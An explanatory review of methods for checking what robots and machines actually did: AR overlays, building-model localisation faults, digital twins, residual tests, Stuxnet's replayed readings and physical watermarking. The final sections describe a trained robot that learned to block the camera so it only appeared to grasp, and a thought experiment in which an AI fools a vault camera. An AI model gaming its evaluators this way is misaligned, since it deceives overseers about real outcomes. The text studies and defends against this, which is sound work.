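Researchers have mostly used robot overlays to show what a robot is going to do. *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning* (Diehl, Plopski and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for checking what a robot has learned before it acts. A virtual robot performs the task in the real surroundings while text describes the current action. A study with 18 participants measured how well people detected errors using three versions of the display. Measuring error detection is more relevant to checking than surveying opinions, but the errors were in a simulation of the robot's behavior, and a real robot can still drop an object that the virtual one carried safely.

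A later thesis from the same university, supervised by Diehl, also measured error detection. In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, Gad (2024) had a virtual arm act out stacking two real cubes. The arm could not move them, so colored slabs marked where each cube would have ended up. Participants saw the planned steps as text and could replay each movement. The arm failed in seven of the ten cases, for example by releasing a cube too early or never closing its gripper.

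Participants identified 97% of the failures. But the study had only four participants, so a single missed failure would change the rate by almost four percentage points, and it made no comparison with another kind of display. In the most instructive case, the arm stacked the cubes in the wrong order. The result looked like a success, and people noticed the mistake only when they replayed the movements and compared them with the plan. The same method could help with a real robot if the replay used measured positions from its log.

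*EVE*, an iPad app, displays the path that a virtual robot has already taken. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) designed it so that people without a robot could record demonstrations for training one. The user guides a virtual arm by hand, and the app draws the path between the chosen points. A semi-transparent arm can then replay the movement so the user can check for collisions with real objects.

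In a first study, ten people ranked the path display highest on average among four versions of the interface. Some of its problems would also affect a display of a real robot's path. Four participants had trouble judging depth on the flat screen, and the virtual arm often hid the objects behind it. The early version drew straight lines between points. Three people asked for a more accurate path, so the final version shows the curve the arm's hand follows. The app can't detect collisions because mapping the depth of the surroundings would require too much computing, so the user has to spot them.

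A second study with 14 people measured whether they could record a task without collisions, how long it took, how usable they found the app, and how clear they found the robot's intended motion. *EVE* had the highest success rate of the four methods tested. But the study did not measure whether people could find errors in a finished recording, so it provides little evidence about how well path displays work for checking.

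NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a 2026 study in which researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University tested a smartphone app that can show a mobile robot's destination, its planned route, or a virtual copy of the robot surrounded by a safety zone. After viewing several scenes, 58 participants answered questions about where the robot was going, what might block it and where a person could safely stand. Their average score was 86.5%, and more than 96% said the app improved their understanding and made them more confident in predicting the robot's behavior.

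NYU Tandon presents this as a significant improvement but mentions no group that answered the questions without the app, so the score doesn't show how much the overlay helped. An earlier headset study, summarized by Wang, Chang and colleagues, gives better evidence that overlays improve prediction. It compared an overlay of a robot arm's planned movement with a flat screen and with no display, and people using the overlay were faster and more accurate at identifying where the arm would move.

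Neither result shows that people can tell what a robot has done. In the smartphone study, the app might have kept showing the planned route even if the robot had left it, and the questions did not test whether users would notice.

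## When the reference model is wrong

An overlay can be perfectly aligned and still mislead if its reference model is wrong. The same is true of any other check that uses a reference model, such as a digital twin.

### How a model goes wrong

Builders sometimes depart from a design, and models omit things that are there. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the BIM*, describe a spot in a university building where a laser scanner found two opposite surfaces 1.78 m apart. The building information model, or BIM, shows the walls 2.63 m apart. The builders may have misplaced a wall, or something missing from the model may stand in front of it.

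A correct model can also go out of date. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) notes that a robot's digital twin can become inaccurate when the robot's surroundings change if it was calibrated only once, at design time. Building sites change constantly. In *Building Information Models to Robot-Ready Site Digital Twins (BIM2RDT)* (2025), a robot looks for traffic cones, barrels and crates to add to the building model.

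AI agents have begun to make reference models too, and a convincing model can be badly wrong. In *Agent2BIM*, Wang and García de Soto (2026) gave an agent five 360° photographs of a laboratory and the width of one door. The agent included 100 of the 103 components in its model but placed only 9 within 20 cm of their true positions. It placed 89 within that distance when it worked from a short smartphone laser scan.

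A wrong model can cause both kinds of error. Suppose a client changes a bracket's planned height from 1.50 m to 1.60 m, but nobody updates the model. If a robot mounts the bracket at 1.60 m, a checker using the model rejects correct work, which is a missed success. If the robot also uses the outdated model and mounts the bracket at 1.50 m, the checker approves it, which is a false success. The false success is harder to notice because the robot, the checker and any overlay all use the same wrong height.

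### Two worlds with the same scan

A scan may not match the model because the model is wrong or because the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. The robot that Zhang and colleagues consider measures its distance from the walls with a laser scanner. It tracks its own movement by odometry, which combines comparisons of successive scans with readings from motion sensors. Odometry measures movement from a starting point, so an error in the starting position carries over into every later position estimate.

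Imagine this robot inside a single room, in two possible worlds:

- In world A, the builders put the whole room 20 cm from its position in the design, and the robot's estimate of its own position is correct.
- In world B, the room is exactly where the design has it, and the robot's estimate of its own position is 20 cm off.

Zhang and colleagues describe "paired worlds", which have the same scan and estimated position but different right answers. No method can use the scan and position alone to give the right answer in both.

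To compare the possible causes, they calculate a residual for each scanned point:

ρ = **n** · (R(θ)**q** + **t** − **p**).

Here **q** is the point's position relative to the robot, and **t** and θ are the robot's estimated position and heading. R(θ) rotates **q** into the building's coordinates. The model describes the wall by a point **p** on it and a unit vector **n** perpendicular to it. The residual ρ is the distance from the scanned point to the modeled wall, and its sign shows which side of the wall the point is on.

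Suppose a room has end walls at 0 m and 5.00 m in the model, and the robot's estimated position is 2.00 m. If the scanner measures 3.20 m to the far wall, the residual is 2.00 + 3.20 − 5.00 = +0.20 m. Zhang and colleagues consider three faults that could explain it:

- The robot's position is wrong. The error can be in either horizontal direction, in the heading, or in all of them.
- One wall surface is out of place, by up to 35 cm. A cabinet that covers most of a wall gives the same data as a misplaced wall.
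- The whole room is out of place.

The table gives the residuals for a 20 cm fault of each kind. It includes a wall outside the door, at 8.00 m, which the robot cannot see at first.

| Fault | Near wall (0 m) | Far wall (5.00 m) | Wall outside the door (8.00 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position wrong | +20 cm | +20 cm | +20 cm |
| Whole room out of place | +20 cm | +20 cm | 0 cm |
| Far wall alone out of place | 0 cm | +20 cm | 0 cm |

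If both walls of the room have residuals of 20 cm, the robot can rule out that only the far wall is misplaced in the model. But it can't tell whether its own position estimate is wrong or the whole room is misplaced until it sees the wall outside.

If the robot has its heading wrong, the whole room will appear rotated in its scan. A room that has only shifted would not look rotated, so a rotated scan rules out that explanation. But an error in the robot's estimated position could produce any scan that a shifted room could, so the robot can never confirm from inside a room that the room has shifted.

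### Why another witness helps and more scans do not

As with the A-Lab's X-ray scans, how well a scan distinguishes the two explanations depends on the ratio of its probabilities under them. In the paired worlds that ratio is exactly 1, and multiplying the ratios from 1,000 scans still gives 1. More scans would measure the 20 cm mismatch more precisely but would not show whether the room or the robot's estimate was off.

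A wall outside the room can show which explanation is right, because the two predict different residuals for it. This works only if the wall doesn't share the room's error. If the builders had shifted the whole floor by 20 cm, the outside wall would have shifted too, and the robot would wrongly conclude that its own position was off.

In simple layouts with walls at right angles, Zhang and colleagues count the witnesses (walls or a trusted starting position) that fix the robot's position in the direction of the mismatch. With one witness, the software adjusts the robot's position to fit and no conflict appears. With two, it can detect a conflict but cannot tell which witness is wrong. With three, it can identify the wrong one because the other two agree. When the suspected fault is a misplaced room, its walls count as one witness because they would all have moved together.

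Direction matters because measuring a wall gives only the robot's distance from it. Measuring the long walls of a corridor therefore doesn't show how far along the corridor the robot has traveled. The fault must also be large compared with the measurement noise.

### Answering only when the cause is clear

Zhang and colleagues built these ideas into software that works as follows:

1. It runs the odometry without the building model, so that errors in the model cannot affect it.
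2. When a scan conflicts with the model, it fits each possible fault separately.
3. It discards an explanation if that explanation leaves a mismatch that another one can account for.
4. If one explanation remains, it names that cause. If several remain, it names none, and it relies on odometry in the directions where they disagree about the robot's position. If none remains, it reports that the robot's position is unavailable.

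They set the criteria for success beforehand, then tested this in simulation with faults of 10 to 30 cm. The baseline was their reproduction of diS-Graphs, an earlier method that estimates how far walls and rooms are from their modeled positions. A program can make fewer errors just by answering less often, so in cases where the cause was unclear, they left out the baseline's least certain answers until both methods answered equally often.

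| Simulated cases | New method | New method, forced to choose | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 faults that could be detected but not attributed to one cause | 120 answers, 1 wrong | 7,196 answers, 51% wrong | 38 wrong per 120 answers |
| 5,600 faults that could be attributed | 5,574 answers, none wrong | 5,595 answers, none wrong | 5,596 answers, 2,705 right |

When the cause was unclear, the version forced to answer did no better than chance, which shows most clearly why withholding answers helps. Being able to withhold answers lost the method only 21 correct ones in cases where the cause was clear.

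On the unclear cases, the baseline was wrong about 31% of the time even on wall faults alone, compared with less than 1% for the new method. The baseline was at a disadvantage because it cannot identify the robot's position as the cause, but that does not explain this gap.

The simulation also included 16,000 faults that the researchers expected to be hard to detect at all, more than in the other two groups combined. The new method gave a cause for only 164 of them. A report of "no conflict" is therefore weak evidence that a building matches its model.

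A separate test used simulated pairs of worlds in which the robot eventually saw a wall outside the door. The robot began with an estimate of its position that was typically accurate to within a few centimeters. Once the wall was visible, the method identified the right cause in all 200 trials with a misplaced room and in 194 or 195 of 200 trials with a wrong position, depending on how far away the wall was, and it never identified the wrong cause. When the starting position was much less certain, the software moved the robot's estimated position by 20 cm to fit the model and raised no alarm about the misplaced room until the outside wall appeared.

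### Tests in real buildings

The researchers also used recordings from a real laboratory and from three floors of a university building. They inserted one fault at a time into the data, so they knew the correct answer.

The researchers ran 168 tests in the laboratory and expected the cause to be clear in eight. The method identified the cause correctly in all eight, and it never attributed a problem to anything other than the inserted fault in any of the 168. The diS-Graphs reproduction wrongly flagged a wall or room in 63 tests, and a reproduction of another method, BIM-Loc, did so in 32. In 1,302 tests on the three floors, the new method again made no wrong attributions, while the other two raised wrong flags in 391 and 1,070 tests.

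These results are encouraging, but the faults were artificial and the researchers built both rival programs themselves. They had also developed part of their system on one of the three floors. So far, only a simulated robot has resolved the ambiguity by passing through a door.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes only one fault at a time. If a wall is out of place and the robot's position is also wrong, neither explanation fits alone. On the floor used for development, the researchers ran the method with the original building model, without inserting any faults. In two recordings, no single fault could explain the scan in 23% and 18% of the outputs, and the robot's position was available in only 75% and 82%. In one place, the method reported no conflict even though the robot's heading was about 8° off.

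### How a correction can hide the fault

Software often corrects a robot's position by finding the best fit between the scan and the building model. If the model is wrong, this correction can hide the deviation an inspector needs to see, as with the overlay method of Bikandi and colleagues.

Suppose a room has two opposite walls and the builders put one of them 20 cm too far out. The software shifts the estimated position by a distance *s* to minimize the sum of the squared mismatches, (20 − *s*)² + *s*². The best fit is *s* = 10 cm. An overlay would then show both walls 10 cm out of place, though one is 20 cm out and the other is correct. An inspector with a 15 cm tolerance would approve both walls, including the one that should fail.

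Zhang and colleagues observed nearly the same effect on real data. In one test they moved a wall by 20 cm. A version of the software that treated every modeled wall as correct shifted the robot's position by about half that distance, so the overlay showed a deviation of only 10.1 cm. With the full method, the overlay showed 19.8 cm.

But the full method cannot always prevent this. On another floor, walls with too few witnesses lost about 49% of their deviation with either version. When the researchers moved part of a corridor lengthwise, the estimated position shifted by 99% of that distance, so the deviation almost vanished from the overlay. The full method's advantage in such cases is that it can warn the inspector. In 84 of the 97 corridor results where it missed the fault and hid most of the deviation, it marked the direction along the corridor as "unverified". An inspector should treat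 that direction as unchecked, even if the overlay matches perfectly.

### How an update can destroy the standard

Updating the model from a mistaken scan does more lasting damage. In world B, the room is correct but the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. If software moves the modeled room by 20 cm to match the scan, the robot's next scan will fit the model perfectly. A second robot with a correct position estimate will then measure the room as 20 cm out of place and raise a false alarm about correct work.

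The simulation suggests that this could happen often with a method that cannot attribute a mismatch to an error in the robot's position or heading. When that was the only error, the diS-Graphs reproduction reported displaced walls and rooms in 68% of runs. The typical reported displacement was 16 cm for a wall and 19 cm for a room. If software had written these results into the model, it would have moved walls that were already in the right place.

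Even an accurate update can destroy evidence. In world A the room really is out of place, and a model updated to show this would help a robot find its way. But if the update overwrites the design, nobody can use the model to discover the builders' mistake.

Wang and García de Soto found that giving their agent an existing building model helped it reconstruct pipes and other building services, but that inaccuracies in the old model could carry over into the new one. The new model is therefore not an independent check on the old one.

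### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate as-designed and as-built models | Keeps the original standard when the record of the building changes | The as-built model can still be wrong |
| Versioning | Lets people undo a bad revision and find the verdicts that relied on it | Someone first has to discover that the revision was bad |
| Human approval of revisions | Stops software from changing the model by itself | A person with only the same scan cannot resolve the ambiguity either |
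| Stated uncertainty | Shows how far a result could be off | The calculation may assume that the model is correct |
| Withholding a verdict | Avoids guesses when several causes fit | The question stays open, and a robot may have to stop |

The first three remedies limit the damage from a wrong answer but don't make the answer more likely to be right. Versioning works best if each verdict records which version of the model the checker used. Li's format for a robot's description of its surroundings allows this.

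Zhang and colleagues combine human approval with withheld verdicts. Their software never changes the building model. When it identifies a misplaced wall or room, it proposes a revision that a person has to check. For a wall, the inspector visits the site and either corrects the as-built model or records an object in front of the wall. For a room, someone first has to check the area where the robot started, because an error there would make a correct room appear misplaced. Both checks add evidence that the scan did not contain, which clicking "approve" on a screen would not do.

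Stated uncertainty is the easiest remedy to misuse. On one stretch of corridor and rooms where the new method withdrew its position estimate, the BIM-Loc reproduction kept matching the scan to the model. Its typical error was 39.5 cm, compared with 11.8 cm for odometry alone, but it reported an uncertainty of about half a millimeter in each direction. This figure was too small partly because the reproduction assumed the odometry was 8 to 10 times more precise than it was. More fundamentally, a calculation that assumes the model is correct cannot include the model's errors.

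A better range covers every explanation that still fits the evidence. In the paired worlds, it would include both the position estimated by odometry and the one that fits the model. In the simulation, such ranges contained the robot's true position in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of fault, compared with 57% to 84% for the baseline's ranges.

### Digital twins of machines

A digital twin's residual is the difference between the machine behavior it predicts and the behavior that sensors measure. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) explains that engineers take a large residual to mean that the twin is wrong if they trust the machine, or that the machine is faulty if they trust the twin.

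Machines change through wear, maintenance and misuse, so a twin needs regular checking. Mertens and Denil designed a system to do this and tested it on a small laboratory crane. After each move, software compares the measured motion with a simulation. If the difference is too large, the software adjusts the twin's parameters to fit recent data. If no adjustment works, the machine has probably changed in a way that the twin's equations cannot describe, and engineers need a new model.

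Updating a digital twin to match its machine has the same risk as updating a building model. If a crane's bearing is wearing out and the software adjusts the twin to match, the worn bearing will look normal. The check also covers only what the machine does in ordinary operation. A twin that has matched a crane for years with light containers may still be inaccurate for heavy ones.

A digital twin can reproduce a machine's movements accurately and still be badly wrong about the forces on it. In *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles*, Karanfil, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) found that the movements of a real wheel loader and its twin matched well. But the twin's figures for the force on the bucket as it dug into soil were wrong by an average of 74%, and its figure for the maximum force was wrong by 118%. The researchers then adjusted the twin's soil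 properties by trial and error, including a 20-fold increase in stiffness, which cut the errors to 10% on average and 5% for the maximum. In further tests with the bucket in other positions, the error in the maximum force was between 3% and 14%.

Before this adjustment, a person comparing the simulation with a video of the loader would have had no reason to doubt the twin, but a checker that compared forces would have flagged ordinary digging as a fault. The twin would presumably need adjusting again for different soil.

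Errors in a digital twin can mislead software that uses the twin to explain failures. In the laboratory system of Alt and colleagues, a digital twin predicts the outcome of a robot's action, and software compares the prediction with the robot's observations to explain any mismatch. If the twin lists a bottle as open when it is closed, the software might conclude that the robot spilled the liquid.

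### A lander that rejected a correct measurement

On April 26, 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over the edge of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The gap between the measured altitude and the onboard software's estimate was then larger than the software allowed, so it classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its readings from then on. The lander was still about 5 km up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

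The sensor had been working correctly. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's technology chief, said the company had designed the software to reject such readings so that a broken sensor would not endanger the lander, SpaceNews reported. The gap could have meant either a bad sensor or unexpected terrain, but the software always treated it as a sensor fault.

The reference was out of date because ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The lander had no AI agent in charge and no full digital twin, but any checker that automatically trusts its model over a sensor could make the same mistake.

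### An independent witness for a robot arm

A camera can sometimes reveal a fault that a machine's own sensors miss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, turned the base joint of a real robot arm 10° away from its commanded angle in a way the joint sensors could not detect. They had trained a model to predict how the view from the arm's wrist camera should change after each command. Their software calculated what the camera would have seen under different possible faults and looked for the best match to the actual view.

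The joint sensors showed no error, but the error estimated from the camera was 10.1°. After the software corrected for this, the arm's typical error in reaching a target fell from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the normal variation between repeated movements.

Li and colleagues also show why the size of a residual is a poor guide to its cause. The prediction model has its own errors, and a fault in the arm can partly cancel them and make the residual smaller. Their method therefore checks whether the residual has the pattern that a particular fault would produce. It still cannot detect a fault smaller than the model's ordinary variation between sessions, no matter how many runs it uses from a single session. A fault-free recording from the same session can remove this limit, much as the wall outside the door does for the mobile robot.

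Correcting a fault that does not exist is harmful too. In a simulated task with a cube, the software normally waited for an alarm before changing any commands. When it did not wait, the success rate of a robot with no fault fell by 7.5 percentage points.

### When to update a twin

Errors in a twin may build up slowly enough for people to act. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a security system for industrial plants that uses a twin to check whether actions are safe. In a simulation, the researchers changed the twin's description of the plant's equipment but not the plant. The safety check got worse gradually, and the twin needed retraining once its parameters were off by more than about 15%. The researchers estimate that retraining would take two to four days but have not measured this.

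An update can also make a twin worse. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warn that a model retrained on a small amount of recent data may learn from corrupted measurements or lose accuracy in conditions it used to predict well. Their software therefore tests whether an updated model predicts significantly better than the old one before using it. In a simulation of metal printing, this approach kept the process closer to its target and broke fewer operating limits than the alternatives they tested.

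The test compares only how well the two models predict the machine's behavior. If the machine has developed a fault, a model trained on its faulty behavior will predict better and pass. Someone still has to check whether the machine was working properly when it produced the data before accepting such an update.

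## When the sensors are wrong or deceived

Every check so far depends on sensor readings, which can be false because the sensor has broken, an outsider has replaced its readings, or the machine being checked has affected what the sensor detects. Broken sensors are usually the easiest of these problems to find because their readings tend to contradict the other evidence. False readings caused by an attacker, or by a machine that has learned to look successful, are harder to find because they may agree with that evidence.

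### Testing a residual

Noise scatters readings around the true value, and miscalibration shifts them all in the same direction. An obstacle can block a camera's view, and a loose cable can interrupt the data. To find such faults, software often compares each reading with a prediction from a model of the machine. Some mismatch is normal, so the software calculates how unusual the residuals are:

*g* = **r**ᵀ S⁻¹ **r**.

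Here **r** lists the residuals, one per sensor. The matrix S describes how large they usually are and how they vary together when everything works. The software raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a chi-square test because, if the residuals follow a bell curve, the chi-square distribution gives the share of healthy readings that would push *g* above any given threshold.

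With a single sensor, the formula becomes *g* = *r*²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the residual. Suppose a sensor measures the height of a robot's hand above a stand, with σ = 1 cm. If the model predicts 21.0 cm and the sensor reads 23.2 cm, then *r* is 2.2 cm and *g* is 4.84. The table shows how three thresholds would perform if the sensor developed a constant offset of 3 cm.

| Threshold for *g* | Residual that raises an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 healthy readings | Faulty readings missed |
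|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | Over 1.96 cm | 50 | 15% |
| 6.63 | Over 2.58 cm | 10 | 34% |
| 10.83 | Over 3.29 cm | 1 | 61% |

The reading of 23.2 cm triggers an alarm only at the lowest threshold. At one reading per second, that threshold would also produce about 180 false alarms an hour from a healthy sensor. Averaging nine readings makes choosing a threshold easier because it cuts the noise to a third, so an offset of 1 cm stands out as clearly as a 3 cm offset does in a single reading. But the alarm then comes later, and a fault that lasts for only one reading may go unnoticed.

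The matrix matters when sensors share a source of error. Suppose two cameras on the same shaky bracket measure the hand's height, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Then *g* is 4.2 if both cameras read 2 cm too high, but 80 if one reads 2 cm too high and the other 2 cm too low. A threshold of 9.21 gives a 1% false alarm rate for two sensors, so only the second case would set off an alarm.

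The test can also miss slow drift. Many controllers continually correct their estimate using the sensor's readings, so the prediction follows the sensor. Suppose the software moves its estimate 20% of the way toward each new reading, and the sensor drifts by 0.05 cm per reading. Ignoring noise, the residual settles at 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 cm. After 100 readings the sensor is off by 5 cm, but *g* is only about 0.06. Occasionally comparing the sensor's reading with an independent reference, such as a mechanical stop at a known height, would reveal the drift.

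Lost data need a separate test, because a residual can't be computed without a reading. Some software fills gaps by repeating the last value, which passes the residual test as long as the machine is supposed to stay still. A checker should therefore also test how old each reading is and treat a blocked view as missing evidence.

Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause, as the paired worlds in the previous section showed.

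### Replayed readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware designed to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines that concealed themselves in different ways. The earlier one, found in code submitted to an antivirus service in 2007, was built to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens and the alarm software would have received normal values. The plant's control program kept running on the false readings, but its commands had no effect.

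The later routine, from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. Langner found that this routine suspended the control program, although many accounts report that it replayed recorded readings. With the program suspended, the stored speeds stopped updating, and the frozen values looked right because the rotors normally run at constant speed.

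Checking the readings' age could have caught the frozen speeds. The looped readings would have passed that check because they kept arriving as new data. But real noise almost never repeats exactly, so a program that compared each stretch of data with earlier ones might have detected the loop. A hash chain would not have helped, since it would have preserved the false readings perfectly.

The noise in the centrifuge hall may have been the best independent evidence of what the centrifuges were doing. Langner argues that experienced staff could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

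No outsider has established how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant. This evidence of the physical outcome comes from outside the control room. But perhaps 10% of these centrifuges broke each year even in normal operation, and Langner warns that something else could have caused the plant's troubles in 2009.

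### Why consistent false data pass

A residual test detects sensor readings that differ from what a working machine would produce. Replayed readings were recorded from a working machine, so once the controller's estimate has adjusted to the recording, the residuals are no larger than usual and the test doesn't detect the replay.

Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, cite earlier proofs that, under certain stability conditions, the test's alarm rate during a replay approaches its false alarm rate. With the threshold of 6.63 from the table, the test would raise an alarm for about 1% of readings, whether live or recorded. Those proofs cover linear systems, in which the response is proportional to the command. Chen and colleagues show that the test can also fail for nonlinear systems, which include most robot arms.

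### Physical watermarking

Yilin Mo, Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues developed a defense called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and a detector checks whether the measurements respond to it. If an attacker replays recorded measurements, they contain responses to earlier random signals and do not match the current one.

Suppose a robot is holding its hand above the stand. Before each reading, the controller tosses a virtual coin and moves the hand 0.5 cm up or down. The sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so a single reading reveals little. The detector works as follows:

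1. It subtracts the height expected without the random movement from the measured height.
2. It reverses the sign of the result if the movement was downward.
3. It averages the results over 100 readings.

With live readings, the average will be close to 0.50 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.10 cm. With replayed readings, the old movements are unrelated to the new coin tosses, so the average will be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.11 cm. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.25 cm, it will give a false alarm in 0.6% of checks on live data and miss 1.3% of replays.

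The drawback is that the hand is always half a centimeter from where it should be. Halving the movement makes the work more precise, but the detector then needs four times as many readings to separate the two cases equally well. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014), by Mo and colleagues, addresses this trade-off in industrial control systems by maximizing the chance of detection for a given loss of control performance.

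Chen and colleagues list several ways to reduce how much the watermark disturbs the machine. A controller can add the watermark only at intervals, make it more or less likely depending on the latest residual, or limit its effect on sensitive quantities. In their own method, they design the watermark together with the controller and the software that estimates the machine's state, but they tested it only in simulation. Alternatively, the sensor can encode its readings and the receiver can decode them. This doesn't disturb the machine, but the sensor and receiver have to stay synchronized through shared secrets or an extra communication channel.

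The test is harder to apply to vehicles and robots because their response to a command changes. The same turn of the steering wheel has a different effect at 20 km/h than at 100 km/h. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) extends watermarking to systems that vary over time. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) uses random signals from the actuators to expose sensors anywhere in a network that report false values.

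A watermark can also help distinguish a fault from an attack. In simulations reported in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017), a fault at a sensor's output set off the chi-square test but not the watermark test, because the faulty readings still responded to the watermark. Replayed readings don't respond to the current watermark, but neither do readings from a dead or frozen sensor, so this method can mistake some faults for attacks.

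Watermarking has other limits too:

- Early designs assumed that an attacker would not use live data to construct false readings. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a more robust watermark for an attacker who knows the system and can read some of the live signals.
- The detector has to run somewhere the attacker cannot reach. At Natanz the malicious code had full control of the plant's controllers, so it could have disabled a detector running on them.
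- The test covers only sensors that respond to the machine's commands. A small movement of the hand changes the reading of a height sensor, but it does not change a fixed camera's picture of a mouse that is already on the stand.

### Sound, vibration and power

Motors draw current, vibrate and make noise, and a device with no connection to the machine's computers can record all three. The experiments described here used 3D printers, which repeat the same job many times.

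In *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (2017), Moore, Gatlin and colleagues measured the current in a desktop 3D printer's four motors with a probe outside the wire. The X and Y motors position the print horizontally, the Z motor sets its height, and the extruder motor feeds the plastic. The researchers printed a small cube 40 times to learn how much each motor's current normally varied. They then changed single commands in the print file and recorded at least three prints of each version per motor. The system raised an alarm if the current's deviation exceeded the largest normal variation by more than 0.1 amperes.

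| Change to the print commands | X and Y motors | Z motor | Extruder motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Movement left out | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Movements in the wrong order | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Movement without feeding plastic | Not affected | Not affected | Missed |

Every change that affected the X and Y motors showed up by a wide margin. An extra command, for instance, raised the deviation from under 0.5 amperes to nearly 2. The missed changes were visible in the recordings but did not exceed the threshold.

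The last row matters most for checking a product. The system raised no alarm when the print head made the right movements without feeding plastic, a fault that leaves a gap in the part. It also raised no false alarms, but the researchers had only about ten normal recordings per motor. A system that wrongly flagged one normal recording in five would still have an 11% chance of flagging none in ten.

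Moore and colleagues also cite detection rates from other studies. One sound-based method detected 77.45% of changes to printed objects. In another study, software identified anomalies with 91.1% accuracy from sound and 96.1% from images. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show which signal is best.

Vibration seems to be weaker evidence than it might appear. *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers* (2026) describes an attempt to identify a printed object from the printer's vibration. With all recordings cut to the same length, software chose correctly 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But vibration added no measurable information beyond the print's duration. Tests of a vibration monitor should therefore check whether it does better than timing the print.

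*Turning Hearsay into Discovery* (2025) shows that an industrial metal printer's power consumption reveals much of the shape of the part it is printing. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could use the same signal to detect sabotage and locate it within the part, but they did not test this.

Such a signal is independent evidence only if whatever might have changed the machine's behavior cannot also tamper with the recorder. *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017) explains that malicious code able to alter the printing process could also disable a safeguard built into the printer. It proposes recording the sound of one print, then cutting up or breaking the object to confirm that it is correct before using the recording as the standard for later prints. Without this check, a faulty design file would produce a faulty standard,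 and every later copy would match it.

The signal also has to depend on the outcome being checked. Motor current is strong evidence of movement but no evidence that the plastic stuck to the layer below.

These methods would need changes for a robot arm controlled by an AI agent. The arm may never repeat the same movements, so there is no standard recording to compare against. Software could instead predict the current from the logged commands and compare it with the measured current. This would test whether the arm made the logged movements, but a light object such as a computer mouse might change the current too little to show whether the hand was holding it.

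### A hand that only appeared to grasp

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a programmed score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. Software looks for a reward function that best explains these choices, and the robot learns to score well on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices.

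Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A single picture contains little information about depth, and the judges evidently took the hand to be around the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this kind of failure mathematically. Each state *s* of the world produces an observation *o* with probability P(*o* | *s*). If a real grasp and a hand merely held in front of the object produce the same picture, a person who sees only the picture has no basis for grading them differently, so training favors whatever looks best.

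Suppose a robot's attempts to grasp an object succeed, and look successful, 60% of the time, while just holding its hand in front of the object looks successful 90% of the time. A robot trained on appearances will learn to hold its hand there, although this never picks anything up. The paper proves that if the best-looking policy is not also the best one, it has at least one of two faults: deceptive inflation, which makes results look better than they are, or overjustification, which sacrifices some of the real result to make good work more visible.

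Neither the proof nor the experiment requires a robot that intends to mislead anyone. To deceive intentionally, a system would have to predict what its observers will conclude and choose an action because it will mislead them. The 2017 robot could have learned its misleading behavior without predicting anyone's conclusions, because training reinforced movements that happened to score well from a poor camera angle.

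Moving the camera would give some evidence of which is happening. A robot that keeps placing its hand in the old position has learned a movement that worked for one view. If it immediately finds a position that misleads the camera from the new angle, its behavior depends on what the camera can see. Even then, it may only have learned to line up two shapes in the camera's image.

If a system has learned a trick that fools a camera from one angle, a better angle may be enough to expose it. But a system that can predict what each camera will show could look for an action that misleads them all.

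### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to study a system of the second kind. An AI controls a vault full of machinery that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place, or interfere with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

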